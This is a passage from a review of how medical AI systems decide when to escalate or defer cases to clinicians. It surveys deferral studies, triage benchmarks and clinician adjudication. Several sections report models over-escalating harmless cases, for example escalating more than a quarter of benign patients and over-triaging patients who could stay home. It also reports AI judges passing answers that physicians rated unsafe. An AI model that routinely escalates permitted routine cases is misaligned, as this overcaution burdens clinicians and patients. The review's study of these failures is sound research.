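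Many tests of learning to defer simulate the human readers, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The system could decide a case itself, pass it to a radiologist, or pass it to a radiologist with the AI's opinion. It escalated 38.2% of cases and was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% for radiologists who always had AI help. Even if all the errors fell on cases the AI kept, its error rate on those cases would be about 4%.

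A simpler system, which could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist, did no better than the AI alone. The researchers suspect that it had too little data to learn from. A rejector given only the type of finding, such as a fracture, did as well as any given more information. Such a rejector is close to a fixed rule that assigns some findings to the AI and others to radiologists. The gain may not be as large elsewhere. AI help raised the radiologists' average accuracy by less than half a point, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' answers into one because different people had read different images. They repeated the result on two larger collections, but the AI answers and AI-assisted readers were simulated.

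### Guided deferral with language models

The system from Strong and colleagues escalates the medical reports it is least certain about and gives the person who receives them its reasons for and against a diagnosis. Its main dataset was 100 reports of spinal scans, each with 18 yes-or-no questions about narrowing at different points of the spine. The researchers obtained the model's probabilities both by asking it to write a number and by training a small classifier on its internal activity.

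Both the written and the internal probabilities could be used to rank cases for escalation, but the internal ones worked better. Averaged over every possible escalation rate, the error on answers that were not escalated was about 0.3% with the internal probabilities and 1.3% with the written ones. These error rates are low partly because about 95% of the correct answers were "absent", so a program that always said "absent" would be wrong only about 5% of the time.

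In a pilot, 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists answered the 30 most uncertain questions, about 5% of the test set. All 20 became more accurate when they saw the model's reasons, and their average accuracy was then higher than the model's. This supports sending an explanation with the case, at least to non-specialists.

### Confidence that is too low or too high

A model escalates too many cases if it is underconfident and too few if it is overconfident. The written probabilities in Strong and colleagues' study were probably underconfident. They were off by 27 percentage points on average, and because only about 5% of the conditions were present, most of that gap must come from overestimating the probability of absent conditions. With a 90% cut-off, the model would have escalated many easy cases. The internal probabilities were off by only 1 point on the usual measure,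 which mostly reflects the common, obvious negatives. The gap rose to 8 points when rarer, less certain predictions were given more weight.

Tang and Chen's OmniMed-Jev study found the opposite fault, overconfidence, in the text version of their image model. On image classification, however, that version's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the confidence of the version that gives a probability for each possible answer. A developer could therefore correct much of the fault by checking past cases and moving the confidence cut-off, which is roughly what CoDoC does.

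The comparison probably exaggerates the text version's overconfidence. Its written answers were right on 127 of 200 classification images, against 128 for the other version. But when Tang and Chen reconstructed probabilities for the text version, the answers those probabilities favoured were right on only 110. On chest X-rays, the average error across all coverage levels was 24.7% for the text version and 1.3% for the other. Most of this gap reflects a difference in accuracy, since the reconstructed answers were right 52% of the time and the other version's 94%. The researchers had trained the text version to list findings but then asked it about each one separately, which may explain why it did little better than guessing.

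Tang and Chen also tried adding "none" to the possible answers, hoping the model would give it a high probability in cases it could not handle. Instead, the model gave "none" an average probability of 40% when its answer was right and 17% when it was wrong. A service that escalated cases with a high "none" score would therefore have sent clinicians the easier ones. Tang and Chen could not explain this result.

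With language models, the escalation rate can also depend on how the developer writes the prompt. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B declined to answer 22% of medical questions when the prompt had no worked examples and 1% when it had a few. The examples raised its accuracy from 37% to 62%, which might justify some of the drop, but a model with 62% accuracy should decline more than 1% of questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found something similar among models that grade clinical answers. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, whereas the two models that agreed best with them never abstained.

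### What old records leave out

These retrospective tests use answers that clinicians recorded during ordinary work, without knowing that a system would later escalate the case. The answers stay the same however many cases the system escalates. In a live service, clinicians would see mostly uncertain cases, and they might read them more carefully or trust the AI too much on the rest. Researchers can test for such reactions in experiments with clinicians, but not from old records. Google DeepMind (2023) itself describes CoDoC's settings as "hypothetical".

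The workload figures have the same weakness. CoDoC's threefold reduction is in the number of reads, not the time they take, and the mammograms it escalates may take longer than average. A replay also has no queue, so it can't show how long escalated patients would wait. A live service may also change in ways the replay did not predict. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, by Allegretto, describes a prospective study in which radiologists read about a third of the mammograms, much as in the CoDoC test, but recalls rose by nearly 15%, as did cancer detection. The software and screening programme were different, so this doesn't refute the CoDoC result, but it shows that reading fewer mammograms doesn't always reduce recalls.

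A replay also usually scores each decision by its immediate result. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) argues that treatment is a series of decisions, and that a choice that looks harmless now can make a later one harder. A prescription renewal service runs into this problem whenever it renews a drug that a doctor would have begun to phase out.

The usual scores also do little to discourage over-caution. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) measures "risk reduction" as the share of the AI's errors that escalation removes from the cases the AI handles itself, so a system that escalates every case scores 100%. The paper also defines the escalation rate. A reader needs both figures, and the clinicians' error rate on the escalated cases, to tell whether the extra caution achieved anything.

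## Tests on written cases: benchmarks that count unnecessary escalation

Most tests of medical chatbots use written cases. A researcher describes an invented patient, decides how urgently that patient needs care, and compares a model's answer with that decision. Many of these benchmarks count only missed emergencies, so a model that escalated every case would score well. Results from the few that also count unnecessary escalation suggest that the best recent models miss about 2% of serious cases and escalate more than a quarter of harmless ones. Smaller models often escalate too little. Both rates depend on who wrote the reference standard and what form the model's answer must take.

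### Benchmarks that look only for misses

*MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) collects 44 invented cases in which an AI's answer could put a patient at risk. Ozkan, a physician, gives each case a severity from 1 to 5 and labels most of them with one of six types of failure. The most common label is missed urgent escalation, with 16 cases. Others include unsafe advice about doses, false reassurance at discharge and invented evidence. No label covers needless escalation, so a model that told every patient to go to the emergency department would avoid most of the failures on the list. Ozkan doesn't rank models and presents the cases as material for inspection. Only one doctor has reviewed them so far. The lack of a label for needless escalation would do more harm if developers used the cases to choose or train a model.

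A benchmark can also favour over-caution if many of its cases are emergencies. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models gave the right level of urgency 89% of the time. But 25 of the 50 cases needed the emergency department immediately, so a rule that sent every patient there would have been right half the time, though it would nearly always be wrong in an ordinary clinic.

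### MedSafe-Dx: both errors in one score

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) penalises both errors. Cortico, a Canadian company that sells software to clinics, gave 20 language models the same 900 invented patients, 640 with serious presentations and 260 with benign ones. The model reads a summary of the age, sex, symptoms and history the patient reported before seeing a family doctor. It gets no vital signs, examination findings or test results, and it can't ask questions. It lists up to five possible diagnoses and may flag one as concerning. Cortico treats a flag on a dangerous condition as a decision to escalate, and anything else as routine care.

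The doctor sees the patient either way, and "escalate" here means that she should do more than a routine visit allows, such as order a scan or refer the patient the same day. An unnecessary flag is therefore closer to over-triage or a needless alert than to an unnecessary escalation to a clinician.

Cortico gives a 7-point penalty for missing a serious case. Flagging a serious case but naming the wrong danger usually adds 1 point, as does flagging a benign case as serious. Cortico averages the penalties separately for serious and benign patients and weights the two averages equally. It then places the result on a scale where a crude rule that escalates every patient as a possible heart attack scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

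Claude Opus 5.5, the top model, missed 1.9% of serious cases, named the wrong danger in 5.3% and escalated 27.7% of benign cases. Its score works out as follows:

- Average cost of a serious case: 0.019 × 7 + 0.053 × 1 = 0.186.
- Average cost of a benign case: 0.277 × 1 = 0.277.
- The two averaged: (0.186 + 0.277) / 2 = 0.2315.
- The crude rule names the wrong danger in 74.4% of serious cases and escalates every benign one: (0.744 + 1) / 2 = 0.872.
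- Score: 100 × (0.872 − 0.2315) / 0.872 = 73.5.

About 60% of the model's total cost comes from over-escalation, even though a miss costs seven times as much. Some other results:

| Model or rule | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% | 73.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.7% | 43.1% | 33.6 |
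| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% | −116.6 |
| Escalate everyone as a possible heart attack | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Escalate no one | 100% | 0% | −301.4 |

The top five models' scores are too close to rank. Further down, Haiku and Llama escalate few benign patients but miss many serious ones, which is the trade-off the theory predicts. But some models sort patients better than others. Opus 5.5 made fewer errors of both kinds than gpt-oss-120b, and it missed about as many serious cases as the older GPT-5.2 while escalating far fewer benign ones. Van Oyen (2026) makes the same observation about newer models in general in *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem*. He is chief executive of Cortico, whose software does the kind of triage the benchmark tests.

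The benchmark has a far higher proportion of serious cases than a family doctor would see, which makes the share of unnecessary escalations look small. Opus 5.5 escalated about 700 of the 900 patients, and 72 of those escalations (10%) were unnecessary. If 5% of a clinic's patients were serious cases and the model's error rates stayed the same, 84% of its escalations would be unnecessary.

### Who wrote the MedSafe-Dx reference

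The first version of MedSafe-Dx shows how a poor reference standard can make models look over-cautious when they aren't. It gave each diagnosis a single severity, however ill the patient was. A patient on a blood thinner who reported black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, counted as benign because the diagnosis was anaemia. To clinicians who read the models' answers, many of the supposed errors looked reasonable. Cortico then checked 150 cases against a new reference based on medical literature. The new reference was enough to decide 142 of them, and the old labels were different in 37 of those. Of the 66 GPT-5.6 Terra answers penalised under the old rules, only 16 were unsafe by the new reference.

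Version 0.3 replaces those labels with rules based on each patient's symptoms, and sets aside cases where the summary is not enough to determine the answer. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real practice, which includes ambiguous cases. In the audit, according to the reference, 27.0% of the models' answers were unsafe on the cases that the new rules set aside, compared with 14.8% on the cases they kept.

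The new reference also has a weakness, because AI models wrote it. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which rank second and fourth on the benchmark, reviewed the test cases used to validate the rules, and Fable 5.1 settled their disagreements. Opus 5.5, which ranks first, helped draft the rules. In the final round of validation, the rules and the reviewers agreed on 196 of 203 cases, but models that make the same errors in judging urgency would also agree. Cortico acknowledges that these three models may benefit and has asked clinicians to check the ratings, but has not yet reported their findings.

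The 7-to-1 penalty is also provisional. Cortico took it from the triage literature, where services tolerate about 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. Those tolerances don't measure harm, and a clinic short of scanners might reasonably choose a lower ratio.

### IyawoBench: three levels of urgency

A yes-or-no flag can't show how far a model errs. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) uses three levels for patients with fever at Nigerian primary health centres: treat here, refer today and refer now. Gabriel and Olawuyi work for Iyawo Health, which runs a triage service in such centres. They created 200 fictional cases based on statistics from 1,200 real visits. Of these cases, 100 need referral now, 60 need referral today and 40 can be treated at the centre.

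Their Escalation Bias Index measures how far a model leans towards referral:

Index = share of emergencies referred at all − share of mild cases treated at the centre.

A model that refers everyone has an index of 1, and one that handles both groups equally well has an index of 0. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
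|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred now (of 100) | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| Emergencies referred today | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| "Refer today" cases rated too high (of 60) | 51 | 34 | 0 |
| "Refer today" cases rated too low | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| Mild cases treated at the centre (of 40) | 21 | 31 | 38 |
| Escalation Bias Index | 0.475 | 0.225 | 0.05 |

By the index alone, Llama 3.1 8B is almost perfectly balanced. It also tells 77 of 100 patients with emergencies such as meningitis or sepsis that they can be referred later in the day. The index misses this because it counts any referral as safe. Gabriel and Olawuyi therefore define three failure modes:

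- Conservative Escalation Bias: the model refers at least 95% of emergencies but treats at most 30% of mild cases at the centre.
- Systematic Downgrade Bias: the model refers fewer than half of the emergencies now, and the share it refers at all is more than 30 percentage points higher.
- Middle-Tier Instability: the model misjudges more than 60% of the "refer today" cases, with errors in both directions.

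Llama 3.1 8B meets the second definition and Llama 3.3 70B meets the third. Sonnet 4.6 meets none of them, because it keeps 52.5% of mild cases at the centre. But the paper's summary table labels Sonnet with Conservative Escalation Bias and Llama 3.3 70B with all three failures, including a bias towards downgrading emergencies, although Llama 3.3 70B downgraded none. The counts are therefore a better guide than the labels. Sonnet still over-escalates often, sending nearly half of the mild cases to hospital or for referral and marking 85% of the middle group as emergencies.

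Gabriel and Olawuyi then rank the models under three sets of penalties. If a missed emergency carries a very high penalty and a referral a low one, a rule that always refers immediately ranks first, and Sonnet is the best of the actual models. If hospitals are nearly full and needless referrals carry a high penalty, Llama 3.1 8B ranks first. Under balanced penalties, Llama 3.3 70B narrowly beats Sonnet, with an average penalty of 1.86 per patient compared with 1.91.

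The balanced result does not follow from the error penalties printed in the paper. With the counts above, they give an average penalty of 0.71 to 0.90 for Sonnet and 0.91 to 1.00 for Llama 3.3 70B, depending on which referral the mild cases received, so Sonnet should rank first. The paper is still right that the best model depends on the penalties. But even a health system with very few hospital beds would need a strong justification for penalties that favour a model that downgrades 77 of 100 emergencies.

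### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. The service had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

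The service under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%), the finding that attracted the most attention. It also over-triaged patients who could stay at home in 83 of 128 answers (64.8%). Across all cases with a single correct level, over-triage was more common than under-triage, at 24.8% of answers compared with 9.0%. The abstract is easy to misread because Ramaswamy and colleagues describe failures concentrated in "nonurgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)", but both figures are the share of correct answers.

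Most of the over-triage occurred when the service knew only the patient's symptoms and history. In cases where the correct advice was to stay at home, 95.3% of its answers over-triaged the patient with that information alone, compared with 34.4% when it also had measurements such as vital signs or blood tests. Any advice to see a doctor, even within a few weeks, counted as over-triage in these cases. One of the four scenarios was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and 31 of 32 answers told that patient to see a doctor, as plenty of doctors might.

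The emergency figure is based even more narrowly, on two conditions: asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such errors in 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the test itself produced much of the emergency figure. They gave the same 60 cases to six other models, varying the wording of the question and the form of the answer. Two AI judges converted free-text answers into letters.

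| Question and answer | Emergency answers under-triaged | All answers within the accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original wording, free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient-style message, letter | 21% | 84.4% |

In the patient-style free-text answers, every emergency that the judges marked as under-triaged had received level C, the second-highest, which means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The models had told these patients to be seen the same day. By contrast, in an earlier experiment on a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. The answer format can therefore make the same model look reckless or careful on a benchmark, and neither format always gives the harsher result.

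The reply's experiment collected new answers for each format, so it can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also could not test ChatGPT Health itself, because it was unavailable in Australia. They focus on emergencies, which leaves the 64.8% over-triage figure largely unaddressed.

The researchers found a hint that more reasoning makes over-triage worse. With a long instruction to think like a front-line clinician, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 86.7% of cases without extended thinking and 81.7% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 85.0% to 83.3%. The extra errors were mostly over-triage of patients described only by their symptoms. But these drops amount to three answers and one answer out of 60, from a single run, and the researchers offer the effect only as a hypothesis. Longer reasoning might raise more possible dangers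 without adding any information that rules them out.

### "Go now if..."

Conditional advice causes much of the trouble with free text. A patient with type 1 diabetes and early signs of ketoacidosis might be told to check her glucose and ketones, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings are high or she can't take them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimate from a keyword search that 60% of free-text answers made escalation depend on information the model did not have. Direct questions to the patient appeared in 37%.

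Conditional advice is hard to score because the correct level of care depends on a reading that nobody has taken. The patient needs to go to the emergency department if her ketones are high, but may not need to if they are normal. The judges in this study scored only the main recommendation and ignored the conditions, so the answer was rated C and counted as an under-triaged emergency.

Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, used the opposite rule and scored the most urgent option mentioned. The same answer would be correct under that rule. But advice to rest at home with a stomach bug, and go to hospital if you can't keep water down, could count as over-triage. Two researchers using different rules could therefore report under-triage and over-triage from identical answers.

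It is also unclear whether conditional advice counts as an escalation. Like other triage advice, it leaves the next step to the patient, so a service that counted only completed handovers would record no escalation, and no one would know if the patient never took the reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest a test in which researchers script the patient's replies in advance, so that the model can ask its question and get an answer before giving its final advice. Such a test could measure whether the model chose a sensible condition as well as whether it recommended the right level of care.

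Brown compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with NHS 111 online, the rule-based symptom checker that England's health service offers. Each got nine of ten invented cases right. Both chatbots sent a patient with a kidney infection to the emergency department, although national guidelines allowed a family doctor to treat her. NHS 111 offered a patient with acute glaucoma, which can destroy sight within hours, a call with a nurse. Brown counts that as under-triage, although the software did escalate the case to a clinician, but the wrong one. NHS 111 asked between 8 and 22 questions in the cases it did not flag at once, whereas the chatbots asked almost none. Ten cases, each tried once, are too few to establish an error rate for any of the three.

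### A queue full of urgent patients

Written cases usually end with the advice, so they do not show how over-escalation affects other patients. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) simulates a queue of 368 invented patients arriving in one session at an Indian district hospital with six doctors. It compares sorting patients once by fixed rules with using an AI system that checks medical records and reassesses everyone every five minutes.

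The AI system raised the number of patients rated "high" urgency, the second-highest level, from 36 to about 178. Their average wait rose from 1.1 minutes to 52.2, past the usual target of 30 minutes. The wait for "critical" patients rose from 0.9 minutes to 7.5. The queue model predicts these longer waits.

Gupta and colleagues think the extra patients were urgent cases that the fixed rules missed. Their simulation can't confirm this. It made patients deteriorate at random, and all 120 patients with medical records had a danger deliberately hidden in those records. The language model they tested separately escalated 118 of the 120, but a rule that escalated everyone with a record would have caught them all. To count unnecessary escalations, the researchers would have needed patients with alarming records but harmless symptoms.

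### Models that escalate too little

Over-caution is not universal. Gupta and colleagues tested a version of Claude Sonnet on the 248 patients without records, and it rated 24.6% as less urgent than their labels and only 6.5% as more urgent. Most of the under-triaged patients were labelled medium urgency but rated low.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three recent chatbots on questions about breathing problems. They under-triaged in 8% (ChatGPT-5.5), 16% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 22% (Grok 4.1) of high-risk answers, and over-triaged in 5% to 7% of all answers. There were only 50 high-risk answers per chatbot, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the chatbots did not send everyone to hospital.

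Reassuring remarks can also lower a model's estimate of urgency. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3% of answers when friends or family played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise, and most changes were towards less urgent care. Cortico told seven models that the doctor suspected something benign and found no consistent change. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different models and remarks.

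The largest failures come from small models. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, on 400 short written episodes in which information was complete, missing, outdated, contradictory or late. The models could answer, ask a question, abstain or escalate. Even when the prompt warned that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one, they missed between 32% and 97% of the escalations that the reference answers required. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, escalated fewer than 2% of the cases that did not need it. Llama-3.2-3B asked a question in 70% of the cases where it should have escalated. Asking is often reasonable, but it is too slow for a patient with warning signs. One author wrote the reference answers, and no clinician checked them.

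Zheng and colleagues give one point for each correct decision and subtract one for an unnecessary escalation and five for a missed one. On their test cases, escalating every case would average −0.38 points. Llama-3.2-3B averaged −0.69 and Qwen3-1.7B −0.82, so both would have scored higher by always escalating.

The researchers then added a simple program that searched each episode for warning phrases and overrode the model when it found enough of them. Missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%, and the false escalation rate rose to between 7% and 17%. Some of the new escalations came from obvious matching errors. The program treated "no blisters" as a report of blisters, and it flagged "pharmacy, lot number" as a numb arm because those words contain "arm" and "numb". It also failed to detect any of 30 trigger phrases after the researchers reworded them.

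## Clinician review: who decides that an escalation was unnecessary

Services usually measure how many of an AI's escalations were unnecessary by asking clinicians to review individual cases and decide whether the AI was right, which researchers call adjudication. It can use real patients instead of invented ones, but clinicians often disagree, so the result depends on who reviews a case, what they see and how the service settles disagreements. In *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026), a study of an AI that checks readings from patients at home, between 16% and 45% of the AI's escalations were unnecessary, depending only on how one combines three reviewers' opinions.

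### An AI that checks home readings

Kim and colleagues tested Sentinel, an AI agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Sentinel rates blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight readings that patients with chronic illnesses take at home, after searching each patient's records. The four possible ratings are emergency (contact the patient within an hour), urgent (within 24 hours), monitor (review within 14 days) and not an issue. The test used 500 past readings from 340 patients. Three clinicians from a group of six graded each reading without seeing Sentinel's rating or one another's grades. AnsibleHealth, which built Sentinel, paid for the study, and all six reviewers are co-authors affiliated with the company.

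On 467 readings, at least two of the three clinicians chose the same level. Compared with that majority, Sentinel over-triaged 105 readings (22.5%) and under-triaged 38 (8.1%). Some of these errors, such as a "monitor" rating where the majority saw no issue, create no urgent work. If only urgent and emergency ratings count as escalations, Sentinel escalated 144 of the 467 readings, and 52 of those escalations (36%) were unnecessary. It missed 12 of the 104 readings that needed escalation. A simpler system with fixed cut-offs missed 2, but 148 of its 250 escalations (59%) were unnecessary.

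### One reviewer or a panel

With a single reviewer, the result depends heavily on who that is. One of the six clinicians rated 0.8% of readings as emergencies and another rated 16%. When the clinicians graded 20 of their own readings again, they chose the same level only about three-quarters of the time.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found a similar gap when testing for the opposite fault, overconfidence. Afrasyab deleted part of a patient's message and asked two clinicians whether the AI's answer properly accounted for the missing information. One clinician approved 52% of the 50 answers and the other approved 70%. A service using only one of these clinicians would have reported a failure rate of either 48% or 30%.

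A panel evens out such differences, but it needs a rule for combining opinions. Kim and colleagues left out 33 readings on which the three clinicians chose three different levels, and Sentinel had escalated 22 of them. The paper's figures give these results under four possible rules:

| Rule | Unnecessary escalations | Unnecessary share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decides, three-way splits left out | 52 of 144 | 36% |
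| Majority decides, splits count as needed | 52 of 166 | 31% |
| Majority decides, splits count as unnecessary | 74 of 166 | 45% |
| Needed if any one reviewer thought so | 26 of 166 | 16% |

The last rule makes Sentinel look less over-cautious but also less safe. It raises the number of readings counted as needing escalation to 175, of which Sentinel missed 35 (20%, compared with 12% under the first rule). The three-way splits arose only because reviewers had four levels to choose from. If the question is only whether to escalate, three reviewers always produce a majority.

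Some studies bring in another reviewer to settle disagreements. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), a third physician decides after reading the first two opinions, a process the paper describes as "not blinded independent scoring". Other studies drop the cases they can't settle. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which tested an AI on questions about cancer patients' records, excluded 11% of the answers in one of its two datasets for this reason. If a service excluded unresolved escalations in the same way, it would lose the borderline cases, where over-caution is hardest to judge.

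A study can also find little disagreement because it defines disagreement narrowly. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) counts a disagreement between clinicians as substantial only if their scores differ by at least three points on a six-point scale, so a 2 from one clinician and a 4 from the other would not count. By that measure, they disagreed about triage advice in none of 40 ratings in one set and three of 40 in another.

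*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends adjudicating disagreements in which one reviewer must be wrong, such as whether a note kept an emergency instruction. Where clinicians can differ for good reasons, it treats the disagreement as information to keep. Reviewers can check whether a patient's answer triggered an escalation rule, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a bruise needed a doctor's attention. For escalations that depend on such judgments, a service could report the share that all reviewers considered unnecessary and the share on which they split.

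### What the reviewer sees

In the hypothetical case of the clopidogrel patient with a bruise, a reviewer who sees only her answers to the chatbot would probably consider the escalation necessary. A reviewer who also reads the doctor's notes may call it unnecessary because of the coffee table, which the chatbot did not know about. The first reviewer is judging the chatbot's decision, while the second is judging whether the consultation turned out to be useful. The second judgment may help a developer choose better questions for the chatbot to ask.

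Missing information also makes reviewers disagree more. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed about 61,000 physicians' judgments of AI answers to health questions. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so giving reviewers fuller files would not make them unanimous.

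Reviewers may also see the AI's reasons, and this matters for the most striking result in the Sentinel study. Kim and colleagues asked two physicians to re-grade the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. The physicians worked separately and then discussed the cases:

| New grade | First physician | Second physician | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above Sentinel's level ("justified") | 7 | 11 | 11 |
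| Between the majority's level and Sentinel's ("debatable") | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Same as the majority ("true overtriage") | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first physician upheld the over-triage label in only two cases and the second in one. The original reviewers' majority rating may therefore have been a poor reference standard. One of the readings was the weight of an 87-year-old woman who had left hospital the day before. She had gained about 12 pounds in two days, a sign that she was retaining fluid. The majority saw no issue, Sentinel rated the reading urgent, and one physician rated it urgent and the other an emergency. The original reviewers also had her records, but they typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on a reading and may have overlooked the change.

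However, the two physicians read Sentinel's full reasoning for escalating each patient but saw the opposing view only as a grade. That reasoning may have alerted them to dangers that the first reviewers missed, or it may have persuaded them to worry about harmless readings. The study can't distinguish these explanations. A fairer test would give the same readings to other physicians without Sentinel's reasoning, mixed with readings where its assessment matched the majority's.

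The "debatable" category also makes Sentinel look better, because Sentinel still assigned these cases more urgency than the physician who re-graded them did. Sentinel over-triaged 10 of the 17 readings by the first physician's new grades and 6 by the second's.

### Why 17 cases can't settle the overall rate

Kim and colleagues did not have the other 88 over-triaged readings re-graded, because these were one level above the majority and clinicians often differ by one level. Even if the physicians had judged Sentinel's reading correct in all 17 cases, the over-triage rate would have fallen only from 22.5% to 18.8%.

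All 17 are among the 52 unnecessary escalations, because a gap of two levels always moves a reading from "monitor" or "not an issue" to "urgent" or "emergency". Even without them, 35 of the 144 escalations (24%) would be unnecessary. In those 35 cases, the majority chose "monitor" and Sentinel chose "urgent". We can't infer much about these 35 from the 17 re-graded cases, because a large gap may come from a reviewer's oversight, while a small one may come from an ordinary difference in judgment.

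The re-grading also covered only cases in which Sentinel was more cautious than the majority. If hurried reviewers overlooked dangers in those cases, they may also have overlooked some in readings that Sentinel rated as harmless. The re-grading could therefore lower the over-triage rate but couldn't reveal any missed escalations among those readings. To estimate both, physicians would have to re-grade a random sample of all 500 readings without seeing any earlier rating.

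### Reasonable at the time or right in hindsight

A reviewer can ask whether an escalation was reasonable given what was known at the time, or whether the patient turned out to need it. The reviewer can reach opposite conclusions on the two questions, because when the break-even risk is low, it is reasonable to escalate many cases that the AI would have decided correctly.

Outcomes can also mislead because the escalation itself may change them. If a nurse had called the 87-year-old woman and a doctor had adjusted her medicine, she might have stayed out of hospital. Someone who looked only at hospital admissions would then conclude that she had not needed the call.

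Outcomes are still worth collecting because they can reveal harm that every reviewer missed. Kim and colleagues considered it impractical to trace outcomes after single home readings, but services that see patients in person may find it easier. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the Kenyan provider Penda Health phones consenting patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they feel better. The researchers also examined safety reports to see whether an AI alert had caused harm, failed to prevent it, or could have prevented it if the clinician had acted on the alert.

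A guideline is another possible standard, and it doesn't depend on which clinician reviews the case. But the scoring rules may count only severe over-caution. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) counts an answer as significant over-triage if it sends a patient with a clearly uncomplicated condition to hospital for aggressive treatment when the guideline recommends outpatient care. An unnecessary call to a family doctor would not meet that definition.

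### Rating whether a deferral was appropriate

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) asked a clinician to judge a different kind of caution, conditional advice such as going to the emergency department if a blood pressure reading was above 180/120. This advice appeared in some of the free-text answers that three small language models gave to 60 written cases. The study's main aim was to find out why the answer format changes triage results. They call such advice a deferral, although the model does not pass the case to a clinician.

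One clinician, a co-author, rated 16 selected answers, seeing only the patient's message and the model's answer. Two AI judges had labelled four of these answers as deferrals, and the clinician considered three of the four appropriate. With only four cases, the true share of appropriate deferrals could be from about 20% to 99%.

The clinician and the AI judges chose the same label for 14 of the 16 answers. In one of the other two, the AI judges accepted advice to monitor symptoms at home, which was also the benchmark's correct answer. The clinician thought it was too early to choose a level of care before seeing whether the symptoms subsided, and labeled the case an appropriate deferral. The other case was an emergency. The AI judges read the answer as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, while the clinician read it as an inappropriate deferral, because the patient needed a definite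 urgent recommendation. By the clinician's labels, four of the six deferrals (67%) were appropriate, compared with 75% by the AI judges' labels.

A service might want to use AI judges because it has too many cases for clinicians to review, especially cases the AI handled itself. Evidence suggests that these judges can be too lenient. In Afrasyab's study, four AI judges approved between 66% and 84% of the answers, while the clinicians approved 52% and 70%. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a paediatric study in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When asked only for a pass or fail, however, the judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe. Judges this lenient would probably overlook many missed escalations.

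### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers will agree on some cases by luck, particularly if they both give the same verdict most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians review 100 escalations, and each calls 40 of them unnecessary. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "unnecessary" in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4) and "needed" in 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree 52% of the time. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), which is 0.58. The second row below has the same 80% agreement, but each clinician calls only 12 escalations unnecessary.

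| Both say unnecessary | Both say needed | They differ | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 52% | 0.58 |
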